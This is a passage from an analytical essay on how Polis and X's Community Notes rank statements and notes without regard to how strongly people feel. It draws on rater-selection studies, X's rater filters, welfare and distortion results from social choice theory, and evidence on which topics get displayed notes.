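The discount on mass turnout also depends on the model placing raters on the correct side. Goyal and colleagues point out that the penalty pulls a new rater's viewpoint factor towards zero, so someone with few ratings looks neutral. Suppose ten newcomers from the + side join the original 20 raters and all rate the note 1. If the model placed them on the + side, the score would stay at 0.5. If it places them at zero, the score rises to 0.72. People who join because they feel strongly about one issue could therefore carry more weight, at first, than established raters on the same side. X counts a person's ratings only after they have made at least ten, which limits the effect.

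When nobody on the − side rates the note, as in the earlier case with everyone at +1, it scores only 0.17. Adding four opponents who reject it raises the score to 0.5 in the version without penalties. The score rises because the one-sided fit had implied that opponents would rate the note about −0.67, and their actual ratings of 0, the bottom of the scale, are higher than that. Selvam and colleagues report a related oddity. When a note's raters are clustered on one side, a "not helpful" rating from somebody further out on the same side can tilt the line so that it is higher in the middle, which raises the note's score.

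X also requires a note to have at least four helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of zero before it appears publicly. If one camp cares about a subject and the other ignores it, the note may never get enough ratings to appear, even if nobody objects to it. On Polis, by contrast, an opinion group with no votes on a statement contributes a factor of one half to the statement's score.

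### Who turns up

These effects matter more because the people who rate a note are almost certainly not even roughly a random sample of their camps. Wojcik and colleagues found that most ratings in the early system came from people who had met the post while using Twitter normally, even though the site had a page of notes that needed attention. Followers of a post's author were much more likely to rate notes on it. Wojcik and colleagues also cite research suggesting that volunteers tended to rate material from the opposing political side and skip material from their own.

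*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) also warns that volunteers may pick material that fits their interests or ideology. The paper used simulations to examine how raters' choices change the algorithm's error rates.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people from 2021 to 2025. A fifth of the raters gave about four fifths of the ratings. This concentration rose between 2021 and 2022 and has stayed high since.

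Raters also kept returning to posts by the same authors. In a sample of posts by accounts with a known party leaning, Nudo and colleagues counted how many different authors each person's ratings covered. On a fitted curve, the number levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when they shuffled the authors at random. The most active raters were the most selective. This fits with people rating what they care about, but it could also happen because X keeps showing them the same accounts.

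The team then estimated each rater's political leaning. Rating a critical note on a Republican's post as helpful counted against Republicans, and rating it as not helpful counted for them. The team scored ratings of notes on Democrats' posts the same way. Even among the least active tenth of raters, the estimates formed two clusters, with a separation of 2.80 on a scale where anything above 2 indicates two distinct peaks. Among the most active tenth, the separation was 4.17.

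That doesn't quite establish that the most active people feel most strongly. The estimate depends on how consistently somebody's ratings favour one party, and a careful rater who mostly sees misleading posts from one party would look partisan too. High activity could also reflect enthusiasm for fact-checking or a lot of free time. Somebody who has rated only one note may care more about it than somebody who has rated 5,000 cares about any of theirs.

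Still, these raters affect the results. Nudo and colleagues reran X's published code without the ratings of the ten most active raters. Of the 152,565 notes that X would otherwise have displayed, 4,587 (3 per cent) lost that status. Of the 111,429 notes labelled "not helpful", 7,768 (7 per cent) lost that label. So the busiest raters seem to matter more for rejecting notes than for getting them shown.

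Without the 10,000 most active raters, the overlap with the original set (notes in both sets divided by notes in either) fell to 87 per cent for displayed notes and 70 per cent for "not helpful" ones. The paper describes these raters as about 0.007 per cent of the total, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is nearly 0.8 per cent.

The simulation probably overstates how much depends on these people's opinions. Removing someone who has rated tens of thousands of notes also removes a lot of data, and some notes would change status if the same number of ratings were removed at random. Nudo and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also switched off the rule that normally fixes a note's status after two weeks, so old notes could change too. Still, the result suggests that it matters who rates, since the notes and the algorithm stayed the same.

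### How X filters the raters

X excludes some people's ratings when it scores notes. It fits the model once, gives notes provisional labels, discards the ratings of people with a poor record, and fits the model again. In 2022 this removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

The record in question is mainly a person's rater helpfulness score. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of X's documentation, defines it as

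$$\frac{s-10h}{t}$$

where $t$ is the number of early ratings a person has made on notes that later received a clear label, $s$ is the number that matched the label, and $h$ is the number of notes the person rated helpful that other raters strongly marked as harassment or abuse. Only ratings from before the label appeared count towards $s$ and $t$, so people can't improve their record by copying the result. To stay in for the second round, a rater needs a score of at least 0.66, as well as ten ratings in total. Those who have written notes must also have a good enough record as authors.

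For a rater with 30 early ratings, 20 matches are enough to keep their influence. But rating a single note with an extreme abuse score as helpful cancels ten matches, so even a rater with 28 matches would drop to 0.6 and lose it.

This filter gives some people more influence than others, but it selects them for agreeing with the eventual consensus. Strong feelings could count against a person if they lead to ratings that the other side doesn't share. Someone who rates only three notes about a local hospital never reaches the second round, just as Polis drops participants who vote on fewer than seven statements. However, according to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the same documentation, X also runs separate models for certain topics, and these skip the rater filter because it would leave too few ratings.

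The same document adds a rule for rejecting notes that almost entirely ignores how many people on each side rate. It takes the average rating on each side of the line. If both averages are 0.4 or lower, their mean is 0.3 or lower and each side has at least three raters, the note is labeled "not helpful". Three people on one side then count as much as 3,000 on the other, though the result still depends heavily on which three people rate, as in the toy case.

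X also has safeguards against unusual patterns of activity. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and a note whose score then falls too low needs more ratings before X shows it. It also checks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together. X holds back every note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note would soon lose its helpful status. According to X's documentation, that model has taken account of bursts of ratings since March 2025. A burst may come from an organised group or from many people who have just seen something they care about.

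The most direct answer to self-selection is a filter that Selvam and colleagues describe in their 2026 study. Some volunteers rate a note because they came across it, and others because X asked them to. The filter recalculates the note's score using only the ratings that X solicited, and if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not show the note. Selvam and colleagues developed the filter after finding that, in the core model without X's other safeguards, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes over the display threshold.

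In the toy case, suppose half of the opponents who rated the note without being asked liked it, giving a score of 0.75. Of the opponents X asked to rate it, only one in ten liked it, giving a second score of 0.55. The gap of 0.2 suggests that the opponents who volunteered ratings were not typical of their camp, and a large enough gap would block the note.

The filter is a sensible defence against manipulation, but it can't distinguish an organised group from people who rated the note because the subject affects them. If a note corrects a false claim about a rare disease, patients may rate it more often than other people, and they may also know more about it. If their ratings differed from those of the people X asked, the difference would count against the note whether or not the patients knew more. Asking people also doesn't remove self-selection entirely, because they can ignore the request,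 and those with no interest in the subject are probably the most likely to ignore it.

As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the correction can stop X from showing a note when the gap is large, but it can't cause X to show one. If ten angry opponents push a note below the threshold while 90 other people scroll past without rating it, the note stays hidden even if most of the people X asked found it helpful.

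## What can go wrong when votes carry no intensity?

Whether ignoring strength of feeling makes a ranking worse depends on what counts as a good ranking. The usual way to make the objection precise is to compare the ranking with each proposal's total welfare, the sum of everyone's gains and losses from it. By this standard, a bridging ranking can go badly wrong, as can any other ranking that uses only votes for and against.

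### Three proposals about buses

Suppose a city asks 100 residents to vote on statements about its buses. Polis has put 60 of them in one opinion group and 40 in another, and everyone votes "agree" or "disagree" on every statement. Statement P is "The city should explain bus changes better", and 54 members of the large group and 34 of the small one agree with it. Statement Q is "Keep the accessible night bus", and 33 and 18 agree. The Polis formula gives

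$$C(P)=\frac{55}{62}\times\frac{35}{42}=0.739,\qquad C(Q)=\frac{34}{62}\times\frac{19}{42}=0.248$$

If every supporter gains one unit of welfare and every opponent loses one, P's total is 88 − 12 = +76 and Q's is 51 − 49 = +2, so the ranking looks right. But suppose ten of Q's supporters are wheelchair users who work late and have no other way home. They gain 50 units each, while everyone else still gains or loses one. Q's total is now 500 + 41 − 49 = +492, more than six times P's, but its score is still 0.248. Q's total would exceed P's as long as the ten gained more than 8.4 units each.

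The opponents could also have a lot to lose. Suppose the city can only afford the night bus by cancelling a daytime route, and Q's 49 opponents lose 20 units each. With all else unchanged, Q's total is −439, and P should rank first after all. The score is the same in both cases. The organisers couldn't fix this by boosting every contested proposal, because the boost would help Q just as much when Q does more harm than good.

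Statement R is "The main route should skip the dialysis clinic to save three minutes". It gets 57 votes in the large group and 38 in the small one. The five opponents are patients at the clinic, and each loses 100 units.

| Statement | Agree (of 60, of 40) | Polis score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: skip the clinic | 57, 38 | 0.869 | −405 |
| P: explain changes better | 54, 34 | 0.739 | +76 |
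| Q: keep the night bus (ten gain 50) | 33, 18 | 0.248 | +492 |

The Polis order is the exact reverse of the welfare order.

Polis is supposed to protect minorities, and it would protect the patients if they formed their own opinion group. R's score would then be (58/59) × (39/40) × (1/7), or 0.137. If the five also agreed with P and Q, those would score 0.623 and 0.191, and R would drop to last place. But Polis forms groups from votes on all the statements. The patients all need the same clinic, but on most other questions, such as cycle lanes, they vote like the rest of the groups they are in, which puts three in the large group and two in the small one. Multiplying across groups protects an intense minority only when it votes as a distinct group. If the five were a separate group but only mildly annoyed, R's score would still fall to 0.137, even though its total would be +90, better than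 P's.

The units here could stand for intensity or for stake, since the votes record neither.

### Why a better formula would not help

The trouble isn't specific to the Polis product. Take any rule that ranks items from votes alone, and suppose it puts item $x$ above item $y$. Suppose also that at least one voter approves $y$ and not $x$. Let that voter gain $t$ units from $y$, and let every other vote be worth one unit. If $A$ and $D$ are the numbers of people for and against each item, the difference in total welfare is

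$$W(y)-W(x)=t+(A_y-1-D_y)-(A_x-D_x)$$

The votes are the same whatever $t$ is, so the rule must give the same ranking. But the difference grows with $t$, which has no upper limit, so the loss from putting $x$ first can be arbitrarily large. With P and Q, the Polis order is wrong if even one supporter of the night bus gains more than 75 units.

The voter doesn't need to reject $x$, because somebody who approves both items might gain one unit from $x$ and a thousand from $y$. Requiring the voter to reject $x$ matters only if each person has the same intensity on every vote.

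This argument applies to a plain count of approvals, the minimum rule and all the formulas of Blair and colleagues. It also applies to Community Notes, because a rating of 0.5 doesn't measure how much the rater cares. So it gives no reason to prefer an ordinary majority vote to a bridging ranking. But it assumes the votes are fixed, and in practice strong feelings can change who votes.

The argument also shows that this error can happen without showing how often it does. If supporters and opponents care roughly equally on average, the side with more votes will tend to have more at stake in total. In the example, Q's supporters gain 10.6 units on average while its opponents lose one, and that imbalance produces the error. An organiser who has reason to expect a similar imbalance, as with a service that a few people depend on and everyone pays for, should trust the votes less.

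### How bad can it get if everyone's feelings have the same total?

An unlimited loss is a blunt result, because it depends on letting one person's gain grow forever. Researchers in computational social choice, the study of voting rules with tools from computer science, usually add assumptions that rule this out and then ask how large the loss can still be. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced the measure they use. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total welfare and the welfare of what the rule picks:

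$$\text{distortion}(f)=\sup\frac{\max_{j}W(j)}{W(f(\text{votes}))}$$

Distortion measures the worst case across all the sets of preferences that could have produced the votes. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always selects the best option.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), gives a simple example. Half of the voters prefer $a$ to $b$ and half prefer $b$ to $a$, so a rule that uses only these preferences could reasonably pick $a$. But $a$'s supporters may be nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 0.5 from either option, while $b$'s supporters get 1 from $b$ and nothing from $a$. With 100 voters, the total utility is about 25 for $a$ and 75 for $b$, so picking $a$ loses two thirds of the available welfare.

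A ratio like this only makes sense when the totals are positive, so it can't be used for R, whose total is −405. Kahng and Kehne (2022), in *Worst-Case Voting When the Stakes Are High*, study an additive version, which measures the loss as a difference. By that measure, choosing P over Q when the ten night-bus users gain 50 each loses 492 − 76 = 416 units.

The most common extra assumption is that each person's utilities are at least zero and add up to 1 across the $m$ options. If voters rank the options, the lowest distortion that a rule without randomness can guarantee grows in proportion to $m^2$. Electing the option that the most people rank first achieves this. With $n$ voters, at least $n/m$ of them rank the winner first, and each of those voters values it at $1/m$ or more, so its total utility is at least $n/m^2$. No option's total can exceed $n$, so the distortion is at most $m^2$.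 Lotteries do much better, with a distortion that grows like $\sqrt m$, but a city would probably struggle to explain why it had chosen its bus policy at random.

Polis votes look more like approvals than rankings. Ebadian, Latifian and Shah, in *The Distortion of Approval Voting with Runoff*, suppose that everyone approves exactly those options worth at least $1/m$ to them. The most approved option then has some number of approvals $q$, each worth at least $1/m$. The best option has no more than $q$ approvers, who get at most 1 each, and everybody else gets less than $1/m$ from it. So the distortion is at most

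$$\frac{q+(n-q)/m}{q/m}=m+\frac{n}{q}-1\le 2m-1$$

The last step works because everyone approves at least one option, so $q$ is at least $n/m$. With 50 options the limit is 99, and no deterministic rule can guarantee better than 48, whatever the shared threshold.

Approvals beat full rankings here because a shared threshold carries a little information about intensity. An approval then means "worth at least this much to me". Polis sets no such threshold, so one participant may agree with anything tolerable and another only with things they badly want. Ebadian and colleagues note that no desirable bound holds when thresholds differ. Their guarantee also applies to the option with the most approvals, which the Polis product doesn't always put first.

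All these bounds probably understate the worry about people like the night-bus users. When everyone's utilities must add up to 1, a person can still care more about one option than another, but can't have far more at stake overall than someone else. Each of the ten wheelchair users would get one unit to divide among the options, and so would someone who finds the whole consultation trivial. This is a reasonable way to stop anyone from claiming an enormous number, but it also assumes away much of the original objection.

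### What a little intensity information buys

Another branch of this research places voters and options at points in a space, such as a map of political positions, and uses a voter's distance from the winner to measure how bad the result is for that voter. Rankings do surprisingly well in this setting. Anshelevich and colleagues report that under the best rule, the total distance from voters to the winner is never more than three times the lowest possible total, and that no rule without randomness can guarantee a smaller multiple.

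This is partly because nobody can lose more from the wrong choice than the distance between the two options. Someone who is nearly indifferent must also be at least about half that distance from both, which adds to the total distance whichever option wins. Suppose P and Q are one unit apart, with ten people at Q and 90 almost exactly halfway. The total distance is about 45 + 10 = 55 if P wins and about 45 if Q wins, so the ratio is only about 1.2, even though the ten lose as much as they possibly could when P wins. A small distortion in this model therefore doesn't rule out overriding a minority that cares strongly.

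Approvals are less reliable in the same space. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2019) shows that choosing the most approved option can be arbitrarily bad, for instance when everybody approves everything. Suppose all voters approve options within the same distance of themselves, and a share $p$ of them approve the best option. Distortion is then at most 3 if $p$ is between a quarter and a half, and at most $(2-p)/(1-p)$ if $p$ is above a half. At 90 per cent approval, that limit is 11. Bridging-based ranking favours items that nearly everyone approves, and approvals are least able to distinguish good items from merely acceptable ones when approval is that high.

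A small amount of extra information can help a lot. Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, define the strength of a preference for P over Q as the distance to Q divided by the distance to P. Suppose there are two options, and each voter states a preference and adds one bit: whether its strength reaches a threshold $\tau$. The best possible distortion is then

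$$\max\left\{\frac{\tau+2}{\tau},\ \frac{3\tau-1}{\tau+1}\right\}$$

This is smallest at $\tau=1+\sqrt2$ (about 2.4), where it is 1.83, down from 3. Knowing every strength exactly would reduce it only to $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), so the single bit provides most of the benefit.

Abramowitz and colleagues also studied a rule that uses only the votes of people with strong preferences. With a threshold of 2, its distortion is 2, which is better than the 3 for a rule that uses everyone's direction but nobody's strength. This is rather striking for the bridging debate because Polis collects only directions. The case for collecting strength is weaker with more than two options. The one-bit method from Abramowitz and colleagues guaranteed a distortion of 3.35, and later work reached 3 using rankings alone, though using exact strengths still lowers it to 2.

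These strengths are relative, so they show that somebody likes P twice as much as Q, but not whether the choice matters more to that person than to a neighbour. A night-bus user and someone with a trivial preference could report the same ratio. The improvement comes from combining the ratios with the assumption that everyone belongs in one space.

It also matters whether people have to report how strongly they feel. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies rankings in which voters can mark a gap as a strong preference. If marking is voluntary, the distortion guarantee stays at 3, because in the worst case nobody uses the mark. But when people do use it, ignoring their marks can increase distortion. Suppose there are ten options, and a mark means that the preferred option is no more than half as far away as the next one. A rule that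 ignores the marks can then have at least 2.8 times the distortion of the best rule that uses them. *Voting with Preference Intensities* (Kahng, Latifian and Shah, 2023) also found significant losses from ignoring marks, using utilities rather than distances. The optional "important to me" button that Polis's makers once proposed would probably be similar, in that it wouldn't help if nobody pressed it, but ignoring it when people did would waste useful information.

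The result closest to the bus example assumes neither a space nor a fixed total. Anshelevich and colleagues describe rules that start from rankings and ask each voter for some of their actual numbers. Asking each voter one question reduces the distortion from the order of $m^2$ to the order of $m$. Asking each voter on the order of $(\log m)^2$ questions keeps it below a constant, however many options there are. Night-bus users could then report "50" and have it counted. But the rule relies on voters reporting honestly and on 50 meaning the same thing to everybody.

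### Dahl's intensity problem

This worry is much older than these algorithms. In 1956 the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority wants its alternative far more passionately than the majority wants the other. He suggested that a modern James Madison might want government to stop "a relatively apathetic majority from cramming its policy down the throats" of an intense minority. Dahl thought it meaningful to place feelings on a scale, using evidence such as what people say about them, but he proposed no voting rule that would account for intensity.

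Balinski and Laraki (2017) describe majority judgment in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*. Voters grade every option on a shared scale of words, such as Outstanding, Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor and To Reject. Each option gets its middle grade, meaning that a majority gave it that grade or higher and a majority gave it that grade or lower. The option with the higher middle grade wins. If two options tie in a large electorate, the rule finds the shares of voters who graded each option above and below its middle grade. The option with the largest of these four shares wins if those voters graded it above the middle grade and loses if they graded it below.

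Their example has seven voters:

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Good | Very Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | To Reject |
| Option B | Fair | Good | Poor | To Reject | Excellent | Very Good | Very Good |

The first four voters slightly prefer A and the last three strongly prefer B. A wins a majority vote by four to three, but B wins under majority judgment because its middle grade is Good and A's is Fair.

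This case doesn't depend on adding up welfare. When each option's grades are sorted from best to worst, B's are at least as good as A's in every position and better in most. Balinski and Laraki call this domination, and they argue that any reasonable method should rank the dominating option higher. The Polis product fails to do this in the earlier example with groups of 90 and 10, where a statement with 90 per cent support lost to one with 70 per cent. If every "agree" means Good and every "disagree" means Poor, the losing statement's grades dominate the winner's. Polis's makers accept such results because they care which groups the support comes from, and a method based only on the overall spread of grades cannot take that into account.

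Balinski and Laraki acknowledge that majority judgment solves the problem Dahl raised only some of the time. In another of their examples, three voters grade A Excellent and B Poor, while four grade A Fair and B Good. That looks like an intense minority facing a lukewarm majority, yet B wins under both majority rule and majority judgment. If grades were scored from 0 for To Reject to 6 for Outstanding, one point apart, A would win by 23 to 15. Balinski and Laraki defend B's win because the voters are polarized, meaning that those who grade one option higher grade the other lower. They think majority rule makes the most sense in such cases, because voters are most tempted to exaggerate and there is no consensus to find.

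Their method wouldn't save the night bus either. Suppose the residents who gain one unit from a statement grade it Good and those who lose one unit grade it Poor. The ten wheelchair users grade Q Outstanding, and the five patients grade R To Reject. All three statements then have a middle grade of Good. The tie-break puts Q last, because 49 per cent of its grades are below Good, and R ahead of P, because only 5 per cent of R's grades are below Good, compared with 12 per cent of P's. The order is R, P, Q, the same as on Polis. A middle grade changes when enough people's grades cross it, but how far they go beyond it makes no difference, which also limits the reward for exaggerating.

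With only two grades, majority judgment becomes approval voting, so applying it to existing Polis votes would not show how strongly participants felt. It would need a new ballot with more grades.

### The premise about total welfare

The bus example shows a failure only if total welfare is the right standard. That standard assumes that units of welfare can be compared between people, and that a large gain to a few can make up for small losses to many. Balinski and Laraki reject it for elections. They say that grades measure a candidate's merit, not a voter's satisfaction, which voters have no practical way to report.

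The assessment depends on how outcomes are judged. Pierczyński and Skowron also consider a measure by which the best option is whichever the most people find acceptable. If people vote honestly, counting approvals always identifies that option, and intensity is irrelevant by definition. R would deserve first place with 95 approvals, and Q would deserve last place with 51, as on Polis. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, treat respect for majorities and respect for intensity as equally important principles and compare rules by how much they erode each. By their measure, majority rule does better than the Borda count, which awards points by rank and so takes crude account of intensity.

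People disagree about whether intensity should count at all, but that dispute matters more for some of the three bus proposals than for others. Ranking P above Q is a mistake only if the gains to ten people can outweigh the mild preferences of everyone else. But even someone who refuses to add up welfare can object to R's score of 0.869. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, contrast the goal of high total welfare with the goal of protecting minorities from very bad outcomes. R fails on both counts, because it leaves five people without a way to reach dialysis so that 95 can save three minutes.

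## Do these rankings favour bland statements over contested ones that matter?

The bus example shows that a bridging ranking can put a minor proposal above one that matters far more, but not that real rankings usually do this. The evidence supports a narrower criticism. Community Notes does pass over contested topics, but the notes it displays tend to be informative. The results from two Polis consultations are more mixed.

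### What "bland" could mean

A statement can be bland because it is vague, like "Transport should work for everyone", because it would change very little, like "The city should paint its bus stops green", or because the people who approve it don't much care about it. A statement can easily be bland in only one of these ways. "The city should check the brakes on every bus each month" is precise and could save lives, but most residents would vote for it without feeling strongly about it.

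Each sense of "bland" needs its own measurement. People or software can rate how vague a text is, as Dong and colleagues did when they found no significant link between ambiguity and support from both opinion groups. To judge how consequential a statement is, researchers have to work out what would change if somebody acted on it. To learn how much supporters care, they have to ask them, or offer them a choice in which showing that they care means giving something up. The objection about intensity depends on this last measurement, which is the rarest of the three.

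### Two Polis consultations

Blair and colleagues applied three bridging formulas to the Seattle consultation on a $15 minimum wage, in which 339 people voted on 54 statements. Each formula put a different statement first:

| Formula | Top statement, in brief | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Polis score | Customers will have to pay more, and may start spending less and going out less | 59% |
| *p*-mean, counting only the lower rate | No business should pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
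| Pairwise disagreement | Something needs to be done about income inequality, and this is "a good if imperfect start" | 72% |

The pairwise winner opens like a platitude, but its second half appears to endorse the wage rise, the matter in dispute. The *p*-mean winner states a firm moral position, though it names no figure. The Polis winner is the hardest to act on. It predicts higher prices and expresses concern about the effects, and both supporters and opponents of the $15 wage could agree with it. Still, higher prices are a serious objection to a minimum wage, so the statement isn't quite bland.

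The livable-wage statement also bridged better than the Polis winner. It had more support, and its supporters disagreed with one another more on other statements. So a different formula put a demand first instead of a worry, using the same votes and no information about intensity.

This is one consultation, and participants cast only 15.7 per cent of the possible votes. Which votes were missing depended partly on what Polis showed people and what they chose to answer, so Blair and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. Their measures also don't isolate salience, so the results can't show whether people who approved the livable-wage statement cared about it more than those who approved the one about prices.

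Their suggested remedy for platitudes, giving them less weight when they split the voters, would change some formulas more than others. Suppose 95 per cent of voters approve a platitude. Pairwise disagreement multiplies the result of each split by $4w(1-w)$, where $w$ is the share who approve the splitting statement. That factor is 0.19 for the platitude and 1 for a statement that divides voters evenly, so the platitude already counts for little. Weights would help with the *p*-mean in the table, which takes the lower of the approval rates on the two sides of a split, however small either side is. The 5 per cent who rejected the platitude can therefore lower another statement's result on that split as much as the other 95 per cent can.

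The Taiwanese consultation on Uber is a better case for Polis. It was part of vTaiwan, an online platform for deliberating national issues. The points of agreement that Small and colleagues report included a demand for liability insurance, which is concrete and matters a great deal to a passenger who gets hurt.

Like the brake checks, though, the insurance rule may matter a great deal to a few people and little to most of those who agreed with it. It also leaves open whether Uber should operate at all. Both cases come from interested parties, since Small and colleagues include the makers of Polis, while Blair and colleagues propose rival formulas.

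Polis also shows organisers the statements that divide people, so a contested statement doesn't necessarily disappear because it has a low consensus score. For each opinion group $g$, the software estimates the share of members who agree with a statement $s$ and divides it by the share among everyone else, written $\bar g$:

$$R(g,s)=\frac{P(g,s)}{P(\bar g,s)}$$

If 54 of 60 people in one group agree with a statement and 6 of the 40 others do, the ratio is (55/62) / (7/42), or about 5.3. Polis multiplies this by a measure of statistical confidence and uses the result to choose the statements that best represent each group.

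Some statements would probably miss both lists. In the earlier example, 33 of the 60 people in the large group and 18 of the 40 in the small one wanted to keep the night bus. The proposal splits both groups nearly in half, so the ratio is only 1.2. It doesn't unite the groups or distinguish them, so an organiser who read only the highlights might never see it. Issues that divide people within each group seem more likely to be missed this way than issues the groups are already fighting about.

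### Which notes X displays

There is much more evidence on Community Notes. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed the notes that volunteers had written by March 2025. Of the notes arguing that a post was misleading, 11.97 per cent were rated "helpful" and shown publicly, 2.81 per cent were rated "not helpful", and 85.22 per cent received neither rating. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share rated helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024.

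The share varies a good deal by topic. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, sorted notes by keyword and compared how often X displayed them with how far they sat, on average, from the middle of the main line of disagreement:

| Topic | Displayed | Average distance from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
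| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

The rate for all notes was 10.85 per cent. The keywords were mostly English and matched only 21 per cent of notes, and each note counted only under the first topic it matched. The scam category included notes containing "fake" or "hoax" unless they had already matched elections, immigration or another political topic. These limits make the exact figures somewhat uncertain, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern with different keywords and earlier data. In that study, X displayed 39 per cent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Around the 2024 US presidential election, it displayed 6.9 per cent of election notes, compared with 14.7 per cent of all notes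 in the same weeks. It also displayed election notes at a lower rate than all notes around the elections in Britain (8.2 against 10.9 per cent), France (12.8 against 16.8) and Germany (8.6 against 11.9), though the gaps were smaller.

The same pattern appears when posts are grouped by account. Among posts that volunteers had written notes on, about 3 per cent of Elon Musk's and fewer than 0.1 per cent of those from Kamala Harris's campaign received a displayed note, while parody and entertainment accounts had high rates.

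Community Notes disfavours contested topics, as one would expect from a system that requires agreement across the main political divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this a consequence of the design. But the system doesn't clearly favour unimportant topics. A note that exposes a fake investment scheme could protect a reader's savings, and such notes do well because almost nobody defends fraud.

Contested notes may also disappear after X has displayed them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2 per cent of displayed notes later disappeared, and that the disappearances were strongly associated with high-stakes topics. According to the paper, inaccurate notes are unlikely to explain most of the disappearances, because earlier research found that the algorithm generally selects good notes.

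### Disagreement or too few ratings?

A note can stay hidden because the two sides disagree about it or because too few people have rated it. X labels both kinds of note "needs more ratings". *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that 88.5 per cent of notes kept that label, and that some never received the five ratings a note needs before its label can change.

A simple lack of ratings can't explain most of these cases, though. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 16.9 per cent of notes had fewer than five ratings, although a note with more may still lack ratings from one side. People don't seem to neglect politics either, as it accounted for 65.2 per cent of annotated posts but 76.6 per cent of ratings. If political notes do badly despite this attention, disagreement is the likelier reason.

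Notes in Greek had a real shortage of ratings, with a median of 19 compared with 37 for all notes. X displayed 7.76 per cent of them, well below the overall rate. When Andreou and Sirivianos reweighted the Greek notes to match the usual spread of rating counts, the share displayed rose to 11.68 per cent and was no longer below the overall rate.

Disagreement has a measurable effect even when ratings are plentiful. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic Community Notes model with two viewpoint factors for each rater and note instead of one. Adding the second factor reduced the typical error on unseen ratings by 6 per cent, from 0.3085 to 0.2899, while adding a third made almost no difference. They interpret the first factor as left against right and the second, more tentatively, as trust in institutions.

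Among notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, X displayed 71.5 per cent of those in the fifth that divided people least on the second factor, but only 11.7 per cent of those in the fifth that divided them most. Without a minimum number of ratings, the figures were 45.8 and 2.7 per cent, so a shortage of ratings accounts for only part of the gap.

Some of the hidden notes may be worse than the displayed ones. Their intercepts were low whether the model had one factor or two, so adding a factor without changing the display rule would not get them displayed. How many ratings a note gets also depends partly on whether it is displayed. The table of topics isn't adjusted for rating counts, so it can't show exactly how much of the gap between scams and immigration comes from disagreement.

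### Do the displayed notes say anything?

A note might appeal to both sides by saying very little. Wojcik and colleagues tested something close to this in a survey experiment on Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes. They recruited a stratified random sample of Twitter users, excluding Birdwatch volunteers, and randomly assigned them to groups. A control group saw a potentially misleading tweet on its own, and a treatment group saw a tweet with a note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with a summary of the tweet's main claim. An evaluation group also saw tweets with notes and rated how helpful the notes were.

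In December 2021, the team surveyed 7,387 people using 38 notes. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading claim than those who saw no note. The reduction was 22 per cent for notes chosen by an older rule, which required 84 per cent of raters to call a note helpful. This makes it hard to argue that bridging selected emptier notes than a plain vote would have. But the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which can make the chosen one look better than it is.

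A further survey in April 2022 tested the chosen algorithm on 15,935 people and 46 notes. The reduction was 26 per cent. Displayed notes may have a larger effect, because the minimum score for inclusion in the survey was lower than the minimum for display. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, although nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

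The result depends somewhat on the question participants were asked. The notes had no significant effect when the team asked whether the tweet was accurate, instead of whether people agreed with its claim. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accepted the correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth.

In a separate experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were also 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that a note cut a post's reposts by 45.7 per cent after it appeared. Over the post's whole life, the cut was only 11.4 per cent, because most sharing happened before the note appeared.

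These results count fairly strongly against the idea that Community Notes selects vague or empty notes. They don't test the complaint about topics, because the surveys used only notes that had already scored well. The team also left out tweets that might cause harm, such as those using images of children to argue against COVID vaccines, which probably removed some of the most emotive material. If anything, the effectiveness of displayed notes makes the gaps more harmful. A misleading post about an election is less likely to get a note than a scam is, and a post without a note keeps its full reach.

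### Do people care most about what divides them?

Evidence about contested topics supports the objection only if people care more about those topics than about the ones they agree on, an assumption that is only partly true.

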